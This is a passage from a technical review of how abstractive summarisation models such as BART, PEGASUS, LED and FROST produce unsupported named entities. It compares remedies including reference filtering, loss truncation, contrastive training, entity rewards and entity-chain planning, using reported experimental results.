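There is no controlled comparison of how many unsupported entities T5, BART, PEGASUS, BigBird-PEGASUS and LED produce. Alambo and colleagues came closest, fine-tuning base-sized versions of all the models on the same 50,000 PubMed papers and calculating precision-source. They also calculated recall-source, the share of the source's entities that appear in the summary. The last column of the table shows the approximate number of entities in the summary for every 100 in the source, calculated by dividing recall-source by precision-source.

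| Model | How it read the source | Precision-source (%) | Recall-source (%) | Summary entities per 100 source entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Chunks of 512 tokens | 55.1 | 8.0 | 14 |
| BART | Chunks of 512 tokens | 58.6 | 5.6 | 10 |
| PEGASUS | Chunks of 512 tokens | 33.8 | 7.4 | 22 |
| BigBird | Up to 8,192 tokens | 34.3 | 9.3 | 27 |
| LED | Up to 8,192 tokens | 59.4 | 6.7 | 11 |

LED scored almost the same as BART, and BigBird almost the same as PEGASUS, which may suggest that a model's starting weights matter much more than its attention pattern or input length. However, T5, BART and PEGASUS also had access to later parts of the document, because they encoded it in separate chunks and the researchers then combined the results. The experiment therefore does not test the effect of truncating the input.

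The pairs also differ when the summaries are compared with the papers' abstracts. On PubMed alone, 17.8 per cent of LED's entities matched the abstract, compared with 17.9 per cent for PEGASUS and 28.3 per cent for BART. The figures in the table also cover a second collection.

PEGASUS's low score is hard to reconcile with other results. Koh and colleagues found that it made fewer entity errors than BART, and Xiao and Carenini measured a precision-source of 67.0 per cent for PEGASUS on PubMed, twice the figure here. One possible reason, shown in the last column, is that PEGASUS named about twice as many entities as BART relative to the source. It found more of the source's entities but also added many more that were not in the source. Alambo and colleagues' version may also have been poorly trained, since its ROUGE-1 score on PubMed was 28.9, compared with 46.1 for Xiao and Carenini's.

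Research on court judgments has a similar limitation. Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2023), in *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs for Legal Case Judgement*, tested legal versions of PEGASUS and LED on Indian Supreme Court judgments averaging about 4,800 words. The legal LED model can read 16,384 tokens, but they gave every model at most 1,024 words at a time and joined the partial summaries, so the comparison did not use LED's main advantage, its capacity for long inputs.

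Deroy and colleagues found that the abstractive systems they tested sometimes gave wrong names or mixed up the people in a case. Processing the judgments in chunks may have contributed. If a judgment names the appellant only at the beginning, a model given only a later chunk cannot identify "the appellant".

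## Does cleaner data or fact-aware training help?

Even a model that can read a whole report learns to add unsupported names if its training summaries contain names that the source documents lack. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the reference summaries, the loss or the pretraining task. Most of these methods reduce unsupported entities in summaries of short texts, but few have evidence from long documents, and some of the gains may come from copying more of the source.

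### Removing unsupported names from the references

Nan and colleagues clean a dataset with a filter that applies the matching rule they use for precision-source. The filter finds the names in each reference summary and looks for them in the source. If a name has no match, the filter deletes the whole sentence that contains it. If no sentences remain in the summary, the filter drops both the document and its summary.

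An XSum summary is a single sentence, so the filter removes the whole pair if one name is unmatched. This shrank XSum's training set by 34 per cent, from 203,540 pairs to 135,155. CNN/DailyMail summaries are longer, so the filter mostly shortened them, from an average of 3.90 sentences to 3.77, and removed only 321 of 287,112 pairs.

| BART's training data | Precision-source (%) | Precision-target (%) | Recall-target (%) | ROUGE-1 |
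|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, original | 93.6 | 73.3 | 80.3 | 45.6 |
| XSum, filtered | 98.2 | 77.3 | 79.6 | 45.4 |
| XSum, filtered, with entity labelling | 98.2 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 45.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail, original | 99.4 | 66.5 | 75.4 | 43.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail, filtered | 99.9 | 66.6 | 74.9 | 43.4 |
| CNN/DailyMail, filtered, with entity labelling | 99.9 | 67.5 | 75.5 | 43.5 |

On XSum, ROUGE-1 fell by only 0.2 points even though the training set was a third smaller. For one test article about plans to give police officers body cameras, the original model generated the wrong location, Pembrokeshire, while the retrained model generated the correct one, Powys.

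The rows with entity labelling add a second task. Nan and colleagues call a name in the source "summary-worthy" if it also appears in the reference, and they train the encoder to find such names. Each source token gets one of three labels: B for the beginning of a summary-worthy name, I for the inside of one, and O for everything else. In the audit report about Port Ansley, "Northfield" would be B and "Transit" and "Authority" would be I. "Maria" and "Quint" would both be O, because the reference leaves her out. The joint loss is

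L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − α Σₛ log p(zₛ | x)

where zₛ is the label of source token s, and α, between 0.1 and 0.5, sets the weight of the labelling task.

On XSum, the labelling task raised precision-target slightly but left precision-source unchanged at 98.2 per cent. This is expected, because the labels help the model choose among names in the source but do not penalise the decoder for inventing one. The task could be more useful for research papers, where choosing is harder because a paper may contain over a hundred entities.

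Stricter filters can lead to larger drops in ROUGE. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) describes one that kept only 62,700 of XSum's 204,000 training pairs. PEGASUS scored 44.5 ROUGE-1 with the filtered data and 47.6 with the full data. The filter also shrank the test set, so the two scores may not come from the same articles.

Editing a reference summary wastes less data than deleting it. *FactPEGASUS* (Wan and Bansal, 2022) replaces an entity that does not appear in the source with a similar one of the same type that does. For example, if the reference says "Mikel Arteta" and the article says only "Arteta", it changes the name to "Arteta". If the source has no similar entity, it removes the entity and the words that depend on it, which sometimes leaves an ungrammatical sentence.

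All these filters treat unmatched names as unwanted, but experts deliberately added related laws to the legal summaries that Bendahman and colleagues studied. A filter would delete those additions along with the errors.

### Ignoring the examples with the highest loss

Kang and Hashimoto (2020) proposed a filter that needs no entity recogniser in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*. They reasoned that a reference summary containing facts missing from the source should be hard to predict, so its loss should be high. They tested the idea on Gigaword, a dataset in which a model writes a headline from the first sentence of a news article.

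A manual check of 300 headlines found that 35 per cent needed facts missing from the source sentence, such as the day Microsoft would release some software. The average loss was 34.3 for these headlines and 20.5 for the others. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80 per cent needed such facts.

Loss truncation has three steps:

1. Train the model on all the data in the usual way, because the losses of an untrained model reveal little about the references.
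2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the cutoff that separates the highest fraction, c, from the rest.
3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for every example above the cutoff.

For Gigaword, Kang and Hashimoto set c, the fraction of training examples to ignore, to 0.6. Only about 35 per cent of headlines contained facts missing from the article, so the method must also have ignored many headlines that the article supported.

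They justify the method with a bound on D, the total variation distance between model text and human text. D is 0 if nobody could tell the two apart and 1 if a perfect judge always could. If K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the distribution of the remaining references, then

D² ≤ K/2 + 2c + c²

Without truncation, the corresponding bound is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to even one reference. But D² cannot exceed 1, so the new bound is uninformative once c is above about 0.41. At c = 0.6, the right-hand side is at least 1.56, so only the experiments support that setting.

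Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline was in the article. The average rating was 3.79 for loss truncation, 3.63 for the human headlines and 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search. However, the model trained with loss truncation also used a different decoding method, which sampled many headlines and picked one from the 10% with the lowest loss. The comparison did not include an ordinary model with this decoding method, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training. The model was also an LSTM, an older type of network than the transformer.

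#### Why many unsupported entities remain

Flores and Cohan applied loss truncation to BART on the five short-text datasets in which they had measured entity losses. They calculated the percentage of outputs with at least one entity (including dates and numbers) that was not in the source.

| Training method | Cochrane | MedEasi | ASSET | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.3 | 35.7 | 17.0 | 68.1 | 76.9 |
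| Loss truncation | 42.7 | 4.6 | 14.2 | 58.8 | 72.6 |
| Truncation by entity loss | 20.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 61.3 | 75.5 |
| Deleting unsupported sentences | 42.1 | 7.0 | 12.8 | 32.0 | 70.0 |
| Deleting whole examples | 37.1 | 9.7 | 22.3 | 66.7 | 69.3 |

These rates are useful only for comparing methods within the study. The CNN/DailyMail rates are far higher than the one Akani and colleagues found for BART, perhaps because their matching was more lenient.

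Loss truncation reduced the entity hallucination rate on every dataset, but by only about four points on XSum. Flores and Cohan found that the losses of good and bad references overlapped too much for a cutoff to separate them. After one pass through XSum's training data, the average loss was 0.049 for references with an unsupported entity and 0.043 for the others. Most tokens in a summary are not part of a name, and their losses hide the signal from the few that are.

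This problem should be worse in long summaries. If an unsupported name adds 3 to the total loss, it raises the average loss per token by 0.125 in a 24-token XSum summary but by only 0.005 in a 607-token GovReport summary.

Flores and Cohan's finer version therefore adds up the loss on entity tokens only:

score = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), over the tokens t that belong to an entity

The method ignores the whole example if its score is above the cutoff. On Cochrane, the change lowered the hallucination rate from 42.7 to 20.6 per cent. But ROUGE-L fell from 37.6 to 21.8, and QuestEval, a measure of faithfulness based on question answering, fell from 0.515 to 0.431.

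The summaries may have become worse because the score adds up token losses. On Cochrane, the loss on an unsupported entity token was slightly less than five times the loss on a supported one, so five supported tokens add more to the score than one unsupported token. The rule can therefore discard an accurate reference with many names and keep one that has few names but includes an invented one. A model trained on the remaining references would learn to name fewer things. On XSum, where unsupported entities had a lower loss than supported ones, the finer rule did worse than the original.

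Direct filtering worked best on the two news datasets, although its results on CNN/DailyMail are odd. Deleting unsupported sentences reduced the rate to 32.0 per cent, but deleting every example with an unsupported entity left it at 66.7 per cent. Deleting sentences also shortens the references, which may have taught the model to write shorter summaries with fewer chances to contain an error.

### Learning from wrong summaries

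Filtering and loss truncation keep bad references away from the model. Contrastive learning trains the model on wrong summaries as well as correct ones, and pushes its representations of the two apart. Cao and Wang (2021) create the wrong summaries automatically in *CLIFF*. The table shows how they altered or replaced one reference, about an owl found in Flintshire.

| Method | Where the wrong summary places the owl |
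|---|---|
| Swap the name for another place in the article | Bettisfield |
| Mask the name and have BART fill the gap without the article | A field in South Yorkshire |
| Have a summariser read the article and continue from the words before the name | Nottinghamshire |
| Keep a model's own summary if it gave a name or number a low probability | A former coal mine in Lancashire |

The last method relies on errors tending to have low probability. In one of BART's summaries, the first token of the invented opponent "Manchester City" had a probability of 0.10, while "Wayne", a correct first name that the article did not give, had a probability of 0.92.

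For each reference i, Cao and Wang also need a second correct summary, j, which they make by translating the reference into German and back. The contrastive loss is

ℓ = −log [exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(sim(hᵢ, hₖ))]

where h is a summary's vector, taken from the decoder's last layer, and sim is the cosine similarity between two vectors. The sum covers j and all the wrong summaries. Suppose that the two correct summaries have a similarity of 0.9, and that the only wrong one has a similarity of 0.8 to the reference. The loss is then 0.64. If training reduces the second similarity to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.40. Cao and Wang add this loss to the ordinary one with equal weight.

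On XSum and CNN/DailyMail, their models scored better on QuestEval than systems that corrected errors after generating a summary or reranked candidate summaries by entailment. Human judges also found fewer intrinsic and extrinsic errors in their summaries than in the baseline's. Extrinsic errors were common on XSum without this training, appearing in 58.7 per cent of BART summaries and 44.0 per cent of PEGASUS summaries, not counting additions that Wikipedia confirmed.

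Artificial errors may not resemble the ones that models really make. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, therefore collected summaries from four language models and had GPT-4o mark the unfaithful words. They compared three ways to use the marks. If p is the probability of a marked token and ε is the weight given to wrong summaries, then:

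- Gradient ascent adds ε log p to the loss.
- Unlikelihood training adds −ε log(1 − p).
- Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts the second's.

The first two formulas behave differently when p is already small. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, log p drops by 4.6, so gradient ascent still pushes the probability down strongly. The unlikelihood term changes by only about 0.01ε. This may explain why gradient ascent helped only when ε was 0.01 and why larger weights could leave a model unable to write coherent text, while unlikelihood training still helped when ε was 0.7.

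For Llama 3.1 8B on short chat conversations, AlignScore rose from 0.900 to 0.918 with unlikelihood training and to 0.928 with task vector negation. The baseline was already trained only on summaries in which GPT-4o had marked no errors, so these gains came on top of filtering. GPT-4o's scores for the summaries rose too, but they are weaker evidence because it had also marked the training data. The marks cover every kind of unfaithful wording, so the results do not show how much the number of invented names changed.

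### Changing the pretraining task

PEGASUS learns by regenerating sentences removed from a text, even if nothing in the remaining text supports them. Wan and Bansal illustrate the problem with an article about a fire in Seattle that has one sentence about a fire in Denver. The Denver sentence shares the most words with the rest of the article, so PEGASUS would select it for removal, and the model would have to produce "Denver" even though nothing in the remaining text supports it.

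FactPEGASUS scores each sentence xᵢ in a document D by

sᵢ = ROUGE(xᵢ, D without xᵢ) + FactCC(xᵢ, D without xᵢ)

FactCC scores a sentence 1 if it classifies it as consistent with the rest of the document and 0 otherwise, so the Denver sentence no longer ranks first. The procedure removes only the top sentence because each additional one could introduce unsupported material.

During fine-tuning, FactPEGASUS uses the edited references described above and a contrastive loss that compares each summary with its document. It also inserts the mask token from pretraining into the source, to make fine-tuning more like pretraining. On XSum, the full system improved on earlier factuality-aware models by more than 40 per cent in token-level errors and 34 per cent in FactCC score. The FactCC result is partly circular, since FactPEGASUS also used FactCC to select pretraining sentences, but a different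 checker measured the token-level errors. Human judges also found FactPEGASUS's summaries of 100 documents more factual.

Clean references still matter with better pretraining. When Wan and Bansal fine-tuned on a few examples, even a small number of non-factual ones could cancel much of the pretraining's benefit.

### Rewarding the right entities

Cao and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximise a reward, and set the reward with their detector of true and false entities. The model still learns from the reference summaries, but the detector first labels every entity in them. A token in an entity labelled non-factual receives a reward of −r. Any other token receives a reward equal to the probability that an ordinarily trained model gives it.

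The value of each token is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the summary, so a penalty on a false name also lowers the value of the words that lead up to it. This could work better than ignoring the loss on unsupported names, which had little effect in the study of hospital records because the model still learned the surrounding words.

The table compares versions of BART on XSum.

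| Training | ROUGE-1 | Word pairs not in source (%) | Entities not in source (%) | Entities judged factual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.1 | 74.5 | 42.0 | 82.8 |
| Loss truncation, c = 0.3 | 44.1 | 73.4 | 41.3 | 83.9 |
| Loss truncation, c = 0.7 | 42.7 | 73.2 | 40.6 | 84.1 |
| Entity penalty, r = 2 | 44.6 | 74.9 | 37.2 | 90.1 |
| Entity penalty, r = 4 | 43.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 | 92.5 |

The last column is biased towards the entity penalty, because the detector that set the reward was also used to evaluate the results. The share of entities not found in the source is a more independent measure. It fell by 9 points with the larger penalty, but about a third of entities still had no match. Matching alone is not enough to evaluate the method, which is meant to keep correct entities even when they are not in the source.

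*MaxIM* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that rewarding a summary only for its usefulness lets the model invent details. Suppose the reward depends on how well a reader can predict an answer from the summary. A short answer needs only a few of the summary's words, so many different summaries earn the same reward. The model can fill the rest of the summary with text that is probable for the topic. For example, if the question is whether the Port Ansley bridge will be rebuilt, adding an invented "with money from Canada" does not lower the reward.

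#### A reward based on an entity hallucination score

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index*, used an entity score itself as the reward. It is the same index that ranked a medical summary with invented conditions above a better one with synonyms. The formula is

EHI = (e^PH + e^EF) / (e^PH + e^EF + e^NH + e^OF + e^LF)

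In *CHI*, Katwe and colleagues define the five factors using the sets of entities in the source (I), the reference (R) and the generated summary (G):

- PH = 2|R∩G| / (|R| + |G|)
- EF = 3|I∩R∩G| / (|I| + |R| + |G|)
- NH = the share of generated entities found in neither the source nor the reference
- OF = 2|I∩G| / (|I| + |G|)
- LF = (|R| − |I∩R| + |I∩R∩G|) / (|R| + |G|)

PH raises the score when an entity matches the reference, even if the source does not contain it. Suppose the reference for the audit report names the Northfield Transit Authority, Delmar Engineering, Port Ansley and Canada, but Canada is not among the report's five entities. A summary with all four names scores 0.51, and one that omits only Canada scores 0.48. With such a reference, training on this reward would lead the model to add the unsupported name.

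Under these definitions, every factor lies between 0 and 1, so the index must fall between about 0.20 and 0.64. Yet the 2025 paper reports scores of 0.0 before training and 0.12 for an example summary, so at least some of its scores must come from a different calculation.

Katwe and colleagues used Flan-T5-Large to summarise meeting transcripts that often exceeded 10,000 tokens, though the model read them in chunks of up to 950. Scores for individual summaries ranged from 0.0 to about 0.55 before training and from 0.3 to 0.6 afterwards. In one example, the trained model no longer mentioned IBM, which was not in the transcript. They acknowledge that the model sometimes copied exact entities at the expense of paraphrasing. The size of any improvement is unknown without a count of unsupported entities before and after training.

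Clearer evidence that rewards can work on long inputs comes from question answering. *KuaFu* (2026) answers questions about compressed records of users' behaviour, and a reward model checks its answers against the full records. Training reduced fabrication from 33.5 to 4.5 per cent on 1,000 questions and hardly changed the completeness of the answers. It changed only the decoder, not the compressor, which suggests that a decoder can learn to fabricate less from the same encoded input. Summaries contain many more claims than a typical answer, so the effect on them could differ.

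### Is the model only copying more?

A model can avoid unsupported names by copying whole sentences. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) reports that a version of BART trained on CNN/DailyMail took about 97 per cent of its words from the source, even on XSum. Such a model would score well on precision-source without having learned to paraphrase faithfully.

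Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, devised a test of whether a method improves faithfulness beyond what more copying would achieve. They divided training examples into four groups by coverage, the percentage of a reference summary's words that occur in the source. They then fine-tuned a separate BART model on each group, without any method for improving faithfulness. These four models serve as controls, because they show how faithful a summary tends to be at each level of copying. A method passes if its summaries are more faithful than those of a control with the same coverage.

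On Gigaword, the most abstractive control had a coverage of 50.3 per cent, and annotators judged its headlines faithful 71.8 per cent of the time. Faithfulness rose with coverage across the other three controls, to 79.5 per cent at 60.6 per cent coverage, 86.7 per cent at 73.6 per cent, and 89.2 per cent at 86.9 per cent. The "expected" column in the table is a linear interpolation between these four points.

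| System | Coverage (%) | Faithful (%) | Expected at that coverage (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| Training only on supported words | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

Loss truncation was more faithful than ordinary BART but failed the test, both on this dataset and on WikiHow, a dataset of how-to instructions. The third method, which ignores the loss on words that an automatic checker rejects, passed only on WikiHow. The selector passed on both. It generates a summary with each control and picks the most abstractive one that a trained checker accepts, so better faithfulness does not have to come from copying.

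Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the improvements from the two earlier methods come mainly from copying, but their figures support only the narrower conclusion that training on more extractive references would have worked about as well. Based on the controls, the increase in coverage from 76.1 to 79.6 per cent should add only about 0.6 points of faithfulness, but loss truncation added 3.8. More extractive references also tend to contain fewer unsupported names, so the controls already benefit from a form of data filtering. With only 200 articles, differences of about a point could be due to chance.

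The evidence for the other methods is less direct. With Cao and colleagues' smaller penalty, BART wrote slightly more new word pairs than before, while the share of entities not in the source fell by almost 5 points, so more copying is unlikely to explain the drop. Wan and Bansal compared factuality at different levels of abstractiveness and report that FactPEGASUS does not rely entirely on copying.

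ROUGE scores suggest that Nan and colleagues' filter did not greatly increase copying. On XSum, the BART model that copied 97 per cent of its words scored only 20.3, compared with 48.3 for PEGASUS, so a large increase in copying should lower the score. Filtering hardly changed it, though a small increase in copying could still have gone unnoticed.

### What carries over to long documents?

The tests of loss truncation, CLIFF, FactPEGASUS, Cao and colleagues' reward, and span-level fine-tuning all used short texts. Data cleaning has more support on long documents. Rehman and colleagues applied Nan and colleagues' filter to LED, and the study of hospital records found a large drop in unsupported entities when LED was trained on rewritten references.

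The copying test may be hard to use on research papers and government reports. Ladhak and colleagues note that the test needs reference summaries that vary in how much they copy. But summaries in arXiv and GovReport generally take most of their wording from the source, so four control models trained on them might barely differ. Extra copying is also less of a drawback when the human summaries stay this close to the document.

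For long documents, a filter should require more than one shared word for a match, to reduce accidental matches. It should also compare the reference with the text the model will read, not the full document.

Filtering out reference summaries that the truncated text doesn't support could remove a lot of data, because a 1,000-token input limit leaves out most of the content that the references cover. With a longer limit, the filter would remove less.

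## Does choosing the entities first help?

An ordinary summarisation model chooses a name in the middle of a sentence, when the preceding words may already require one, as in the coffee summary. Several methods instead make the model list the entities it will mention, in an entity chain, before it writes the summary.

Researchers can teach this without changing the model's design, because only the training target changes. For the audit report on the Port Ansley bridge, the target would normally be the reference summary alone. With an entity chain, it becomes:

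> Entities: Northfield Transit Authority | Delmar Engineering | Port Ansley | Kessler Foundation. Summary: The Northfield Transit Authority has hired Delmar Engineering to rebuild the Port Ansley bridge, and the Kessler Foundation will pay.

In practice, special tokens replace the words "Entities" and "Summary". If x is the source, c the chain and y the summary, the model learns

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | c, x)

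The factor p(c | x) models the choice of entities, and p(y | c, x) models the writing of the summary. A single decoder generates the chain and then the summary. While generating the summary, it attends to the chain and the words written so far through self-attention, and still attends to the source through cross-attention.

When the model writes the entity chain, it isn't completing a sentence that already makes a place name likely, so the source should have more influence on which entities it chooses. Software can also check the chain before the model writes the summary. But the formula doesn't require the entities in the chain to appear in the source. If the reference summaries contain unsupported names, the training chains will too, and the model will learn to include guessed names in the chain.

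### JAENS: a list learned from clean references

Nan and colleagues tested one such method, JAENS (joint salient entity and summary generation). To keep unsupported names out of the training chains, they used their filtered data, in which every name in a reference summary has a match in the source. The table compares BART with and without the chain on three news datasets, with scores averaged over five runs.

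| Training | Precision-source (%) | Precision-target (%) | Recall-target (%) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, filtered | 98.2 | 77.3 | 79.6 | 45.4 |
| XSum, filtered, with JAENS | 99.0 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 43.4 |
| CNN/DailyMail, filtered | 99.9 | 66.6 | 74.9 | 43.4 |
| CNN/DailyMail, filtered, with JAENS | 99.9 | 68.4 | 76.4 | 42.4 |
| Newsroom, filtered | 98.0 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 47.7 |
| Newsroom, filtered, with JAENS | 98.3 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 46.6 |

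On XSum, most of the reduction in unmatched names came from filtering, which cut their share from 6.4 to 1.8 per cent. JAENS then nearly halved that share, to 1.0 per cent, but ROUGE-1 fell to 43.4, from 45.6 for the original model. Nan and colleagues suggest that the longer, more complex output may have hurt the summaries.

On the other two datasets, filtering left few unmatched names to remove, and the chain mainly changed which of the source's names the model used. Precision-target rose by 1.8 points on CNN/DailyMail and 3.5 on Newsroom, so a larger share of the model's names also appeared in the human-written summaries.

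### FROST: planning in pretraining too

*Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* introduced FROST, which builds on PEGASUS. In pretraining, both models regenerate sentences removed from a document, but FROST first lists the entities in those sentences, including dates and numbers. The researchers pretrained PEGASUS this way for a million more steps, then fine-tuned it on summaries preceded by lists of their entities.

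Unlike JAENS, which lowered ROUGE, FROST raised ROUGE-1 from 47.6 to 47.8 on XSum and from 44.1 to 45.1 on CNN/DailyMail. The extra pretraining explains little of this contrast, because PEGASUS fine-tuned with chains but without the extra pretraining still scored 47.4 and 44.9. JAENS and FROST also differ in their base models, training data and chain contents, and neither study shows which of these differences mattered.

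The entity chain slightly improved the choice of entities. On XSum, the F1 score for agreement with the reference's entities rose from 53.5 to 55.5. When FROST was given the correct chain, taken from the reference summary, F1 rose to 98.6 and ROUGE-1 to 58.2. This suggests that FROST can follow a correct chain almost perfectly but often fails to generate one itself.

#### Dropping unsupported entities

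Because the chain comes first, software can correct it before the model writes the summary:

1. FROST generates a chain.
2. Software deletes any entity, or part of one, that does not occur in the source.
3. The decoder continues from the edited chain and writes a summary.

One XSum article reports that the football club Walsall has signed a defender, Luke Leahy. FROST's entity chain listed Walsall, Falkirk, "Liam Leahy" and "two", and its summary mentioned a two-year deal. After the drop step removed "Liam" and "two", the new summary had Walsall signing "Falkirk defender Leahy on a free transfer".

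The summary no longer contains the wrong first name, but it also omits the length of the contract, which the reference summary confirms. The claim about the transfer is also doubtful, because a version of FROST trained on filtered data contradicted it when given the same edited chain, writing that Walsall had paid an undisclosed fee. At least one of the two claims is false. Editing the chain cannot prevent such errors, because neither claim contains a name, date or number.

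To measure the effect, the researchers split XSum's test set into about 3,500 articles that contain every entity in their reference summary and about 7,800 that lack at least one. Entity precision in the table is like precision-source but also counts dates and numbers. For the human scores, three people rated the faithfulness of summaries from 1 to 5, using 50 articles from each group.

| Training data | Model | Entity precision, none missing (%) | Human score, none missing | Entity precision, some missing (%) | Human score, some missing |
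|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | PEGASUS | 80.0 | 4.20 | 36.1 | 3.15 |
| Full | FROST | 75.1 | 4.13 | 35.7 | 3.31 |
| Full | FROST with drop step | 94.3 | 4.09 | 74.6 | 3.53 |
| Filtered | PEGASUS | 88.7 | 4.39 | 50.1 | 3.37 |
| Filtered | FROST | 80.6 | 4.19 | 49.1 | 3.55 |
| Filtered | FROST with drop step | 94.3 | 4.41 | 82.6 | 3.85 |

Planning alone lowered entity precision in all four comparisons with PEGASUS, and the paper concludes that planning does not ensure faithfulness. The drop step produced the large gains. Even with that step, precision stayed below 100 per cent because the decoder can still use entities outside the chain.

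The human scores changed much less. Where the article contained all the reference's entities, no two systems differed significantly. In the harder group, the drop step raised FROST's score by 0.22 points with the full training data and 0.30 with the filtered data, but neither gain was significant. The system combining filtering, planning and the drop step did score significantly higher than PEGASUS trained on either set.

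In the harder group, where the references contain outside information, the drop step also lowered ROUGE-1 from 49.0 to 44.9 for FROST trained on the full data. Some of the deleted details were presumably true, like the length of Leahy's contract.

### Why long summaries strain a plan

FROST's decoder could produce at most 256 tokens, shared between the chain and the summary. A GovReport reference summary has roughly 600 words, more than twice that limit even without a chain. The limit also affected pretraining. PEGASUS removes more sentences from longer documents, but FROST removed at most five so that the chain and the sentences would fit within the limit.

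FROST's longest summaries came from BillSum, a dataset of US congressional bills whose reference summaries average 15 entities. Planning raised the entity F1 score there from 61.9 to 63.4. However, the model read only the first 1,024 tokens of each bill, so this did not test long input.

A larger output limit would solve only part of the problem. In a 600-word summary, the model may need a name several hundred tokens after listing it, and it must track which names it has already used. *SPEER* raises this concern about hospital summaries, some of which mention more than 100 distinct medical concepts.

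*Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (Narayan, Maynez and colleagues, 2022) tested longer plans on LongT5, with inputs of up to 4,096 tokens and outputs of up to 512. The plans are questions and answers, such as "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970?" and "Ford". One dataset pairs television transcripts of about 8,000 words with short plot summaries. In that dataset, adding the plan lengthened the average target from 127 to 598 words, so a model that wrote the whole plan first could run out of room for the summary.

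#### Planning one sentence at a time

To avoid this, Narayan and colleagues also trained a version that plans one sentence, writes it, and then plans the next. A third version writes only the answers before the summary. They describe it as an extension of FROST, because a list of answers resembles an entity chain. The table shows the percentage of summary sentences that an entailment model classified as following from the source.

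| Model | Web pages answering a query | Web pages about one topic | Television transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongT5 without a plan | 82.5 | 56.1 | 8.4 |
| All answers first | 83.4 | 52.1 | 9.6 |
| All questions and answers first | 83.6 | 60.6 | 8.5 |
| One sentence at a time | 84.8 | 64.4 | 20.8 |
| One sentence at a time, with drop step | 85.5 | 66.6 | 24.1 |

Planning one sentence at a time gave the best result on all three datasets, while the plan most like an entity chain lowered the score on one of them. The drop step removes questions that the source cannot answer. On the transcripts, limiting each sentence to one question without checking the answer worked about as well (24.8 per cent). Part of the benefit may therefore come from simpler sentences, which make fewer claims that could be wrong.

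The FROST paper had reached the opposite conclusion about sentence-level planning. On CNN/DailyMail, one chain for the whole summary gave better ROUGE scores and a better choice of entities than a separate chain for each sentence. The results are compatible, because Narayan and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence model was more faithful than the version with all the answers first but also had lower ROUGE scores.

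The entailment scores cover whole sentences, so they do not show how many names the plans kept out. *SPEER* did count entities, in summaries of hospital notes by Mistral and Zephyr, two language models that each have 7 billion parameters and no separate encoder. A smaller classifier first selects the medical concepts that belong in the summary. The study compared two ways of giving this selection to the language model. One adds a list of the concepts after the notes. The other, SPEER, marks the concepts where they occur in the notes, and before writing each sentence, the model lists the marked terms it will use.

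Averaged over three test sets, 12.6 per cent of the entity mentions in Mistral's summaries had no match in the notes without guidance. The list increased this to 15.1 per cent, while SPEER reduced it to 7.8 per cent. The researchers suspect that the list drew the model's attention away from the notes and towards the names alone. For Zephyr, the list made little difference on average, and SPEER reduced the rate to 8.4 per cent.

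A step-by-step comparison on one test set separates the effects of SPEER's two parts. Zephyr's rate was 15.2 per cent with the selected terms in a list, 14.7 per cent with the terms marked in the notes, and 12.2 per cent when sentence plans were added to the marked terms. Planning each sentence therefore helped more than marking the terms in the notes instead of listing them.

A plan can also consist of whole sentences from the source. Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, asked language models to pick out 30 important sentences from a GovReport document and base the summary on them. With Qwen3-8B, selecting the sentences and writing the summary in two steps raised the SummaC score from 48.0 to 65.7, whereas doing both in one pass lowered the score to 46.5. But with two steps, the share of individual claims that the source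 supported rose only from 90.0 to 91.1 per cent, so much of the SummaC gain may reflect wording closer to the source. The study did not count unsupported names.

### A direct test with LED on research papers

PubMed abstracts are short enough for a single entity list and a summary to fit in one output, so they are a better test of JAENS than government reports. Rehman and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of LED on 2,000 PubMed papers, with inputs of up to 8,192 tokens and outputs of up to 512. They then repeated the training on filtered references, with and without JAENS.

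| Training | Precision-source, unique names (%) | Precision-source, all mentions (%) | F1-target, unique names (%) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 93.4 | 94.8 | 43.8 | 35.1 |
| Filtered references | 96.0 | 96.8 | 40.2 | 33.2 |
| Filtered references with JAENS | 92.2 | 89.4 | 40.2 | 30.2 |

Filtering reduced the share of unique names without a match from 6.6 to 4.0 per cent. This is some evidence that the method works on long documents as well as on news. Adding JAENS reversed the gain and left precision-source slightly below the original model's. ROUGE-1 fell at both steps.

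The result is worse when all mentions are counted. With JAENS, 10.6 per cent had no match, more than three times the rate with filtering alone. In the other two versions, precision was higher for all mentions than for unique names, so the models repeated supported names more often than unsupported ones. With JAENS, precision was lower for all mentions, possibly because a wrong name in the list led the model to repeat it in the summary. The scores may also include the list, since Rehman and colleagues do not say they removed it before scoring.

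#### Why did the list fail here?

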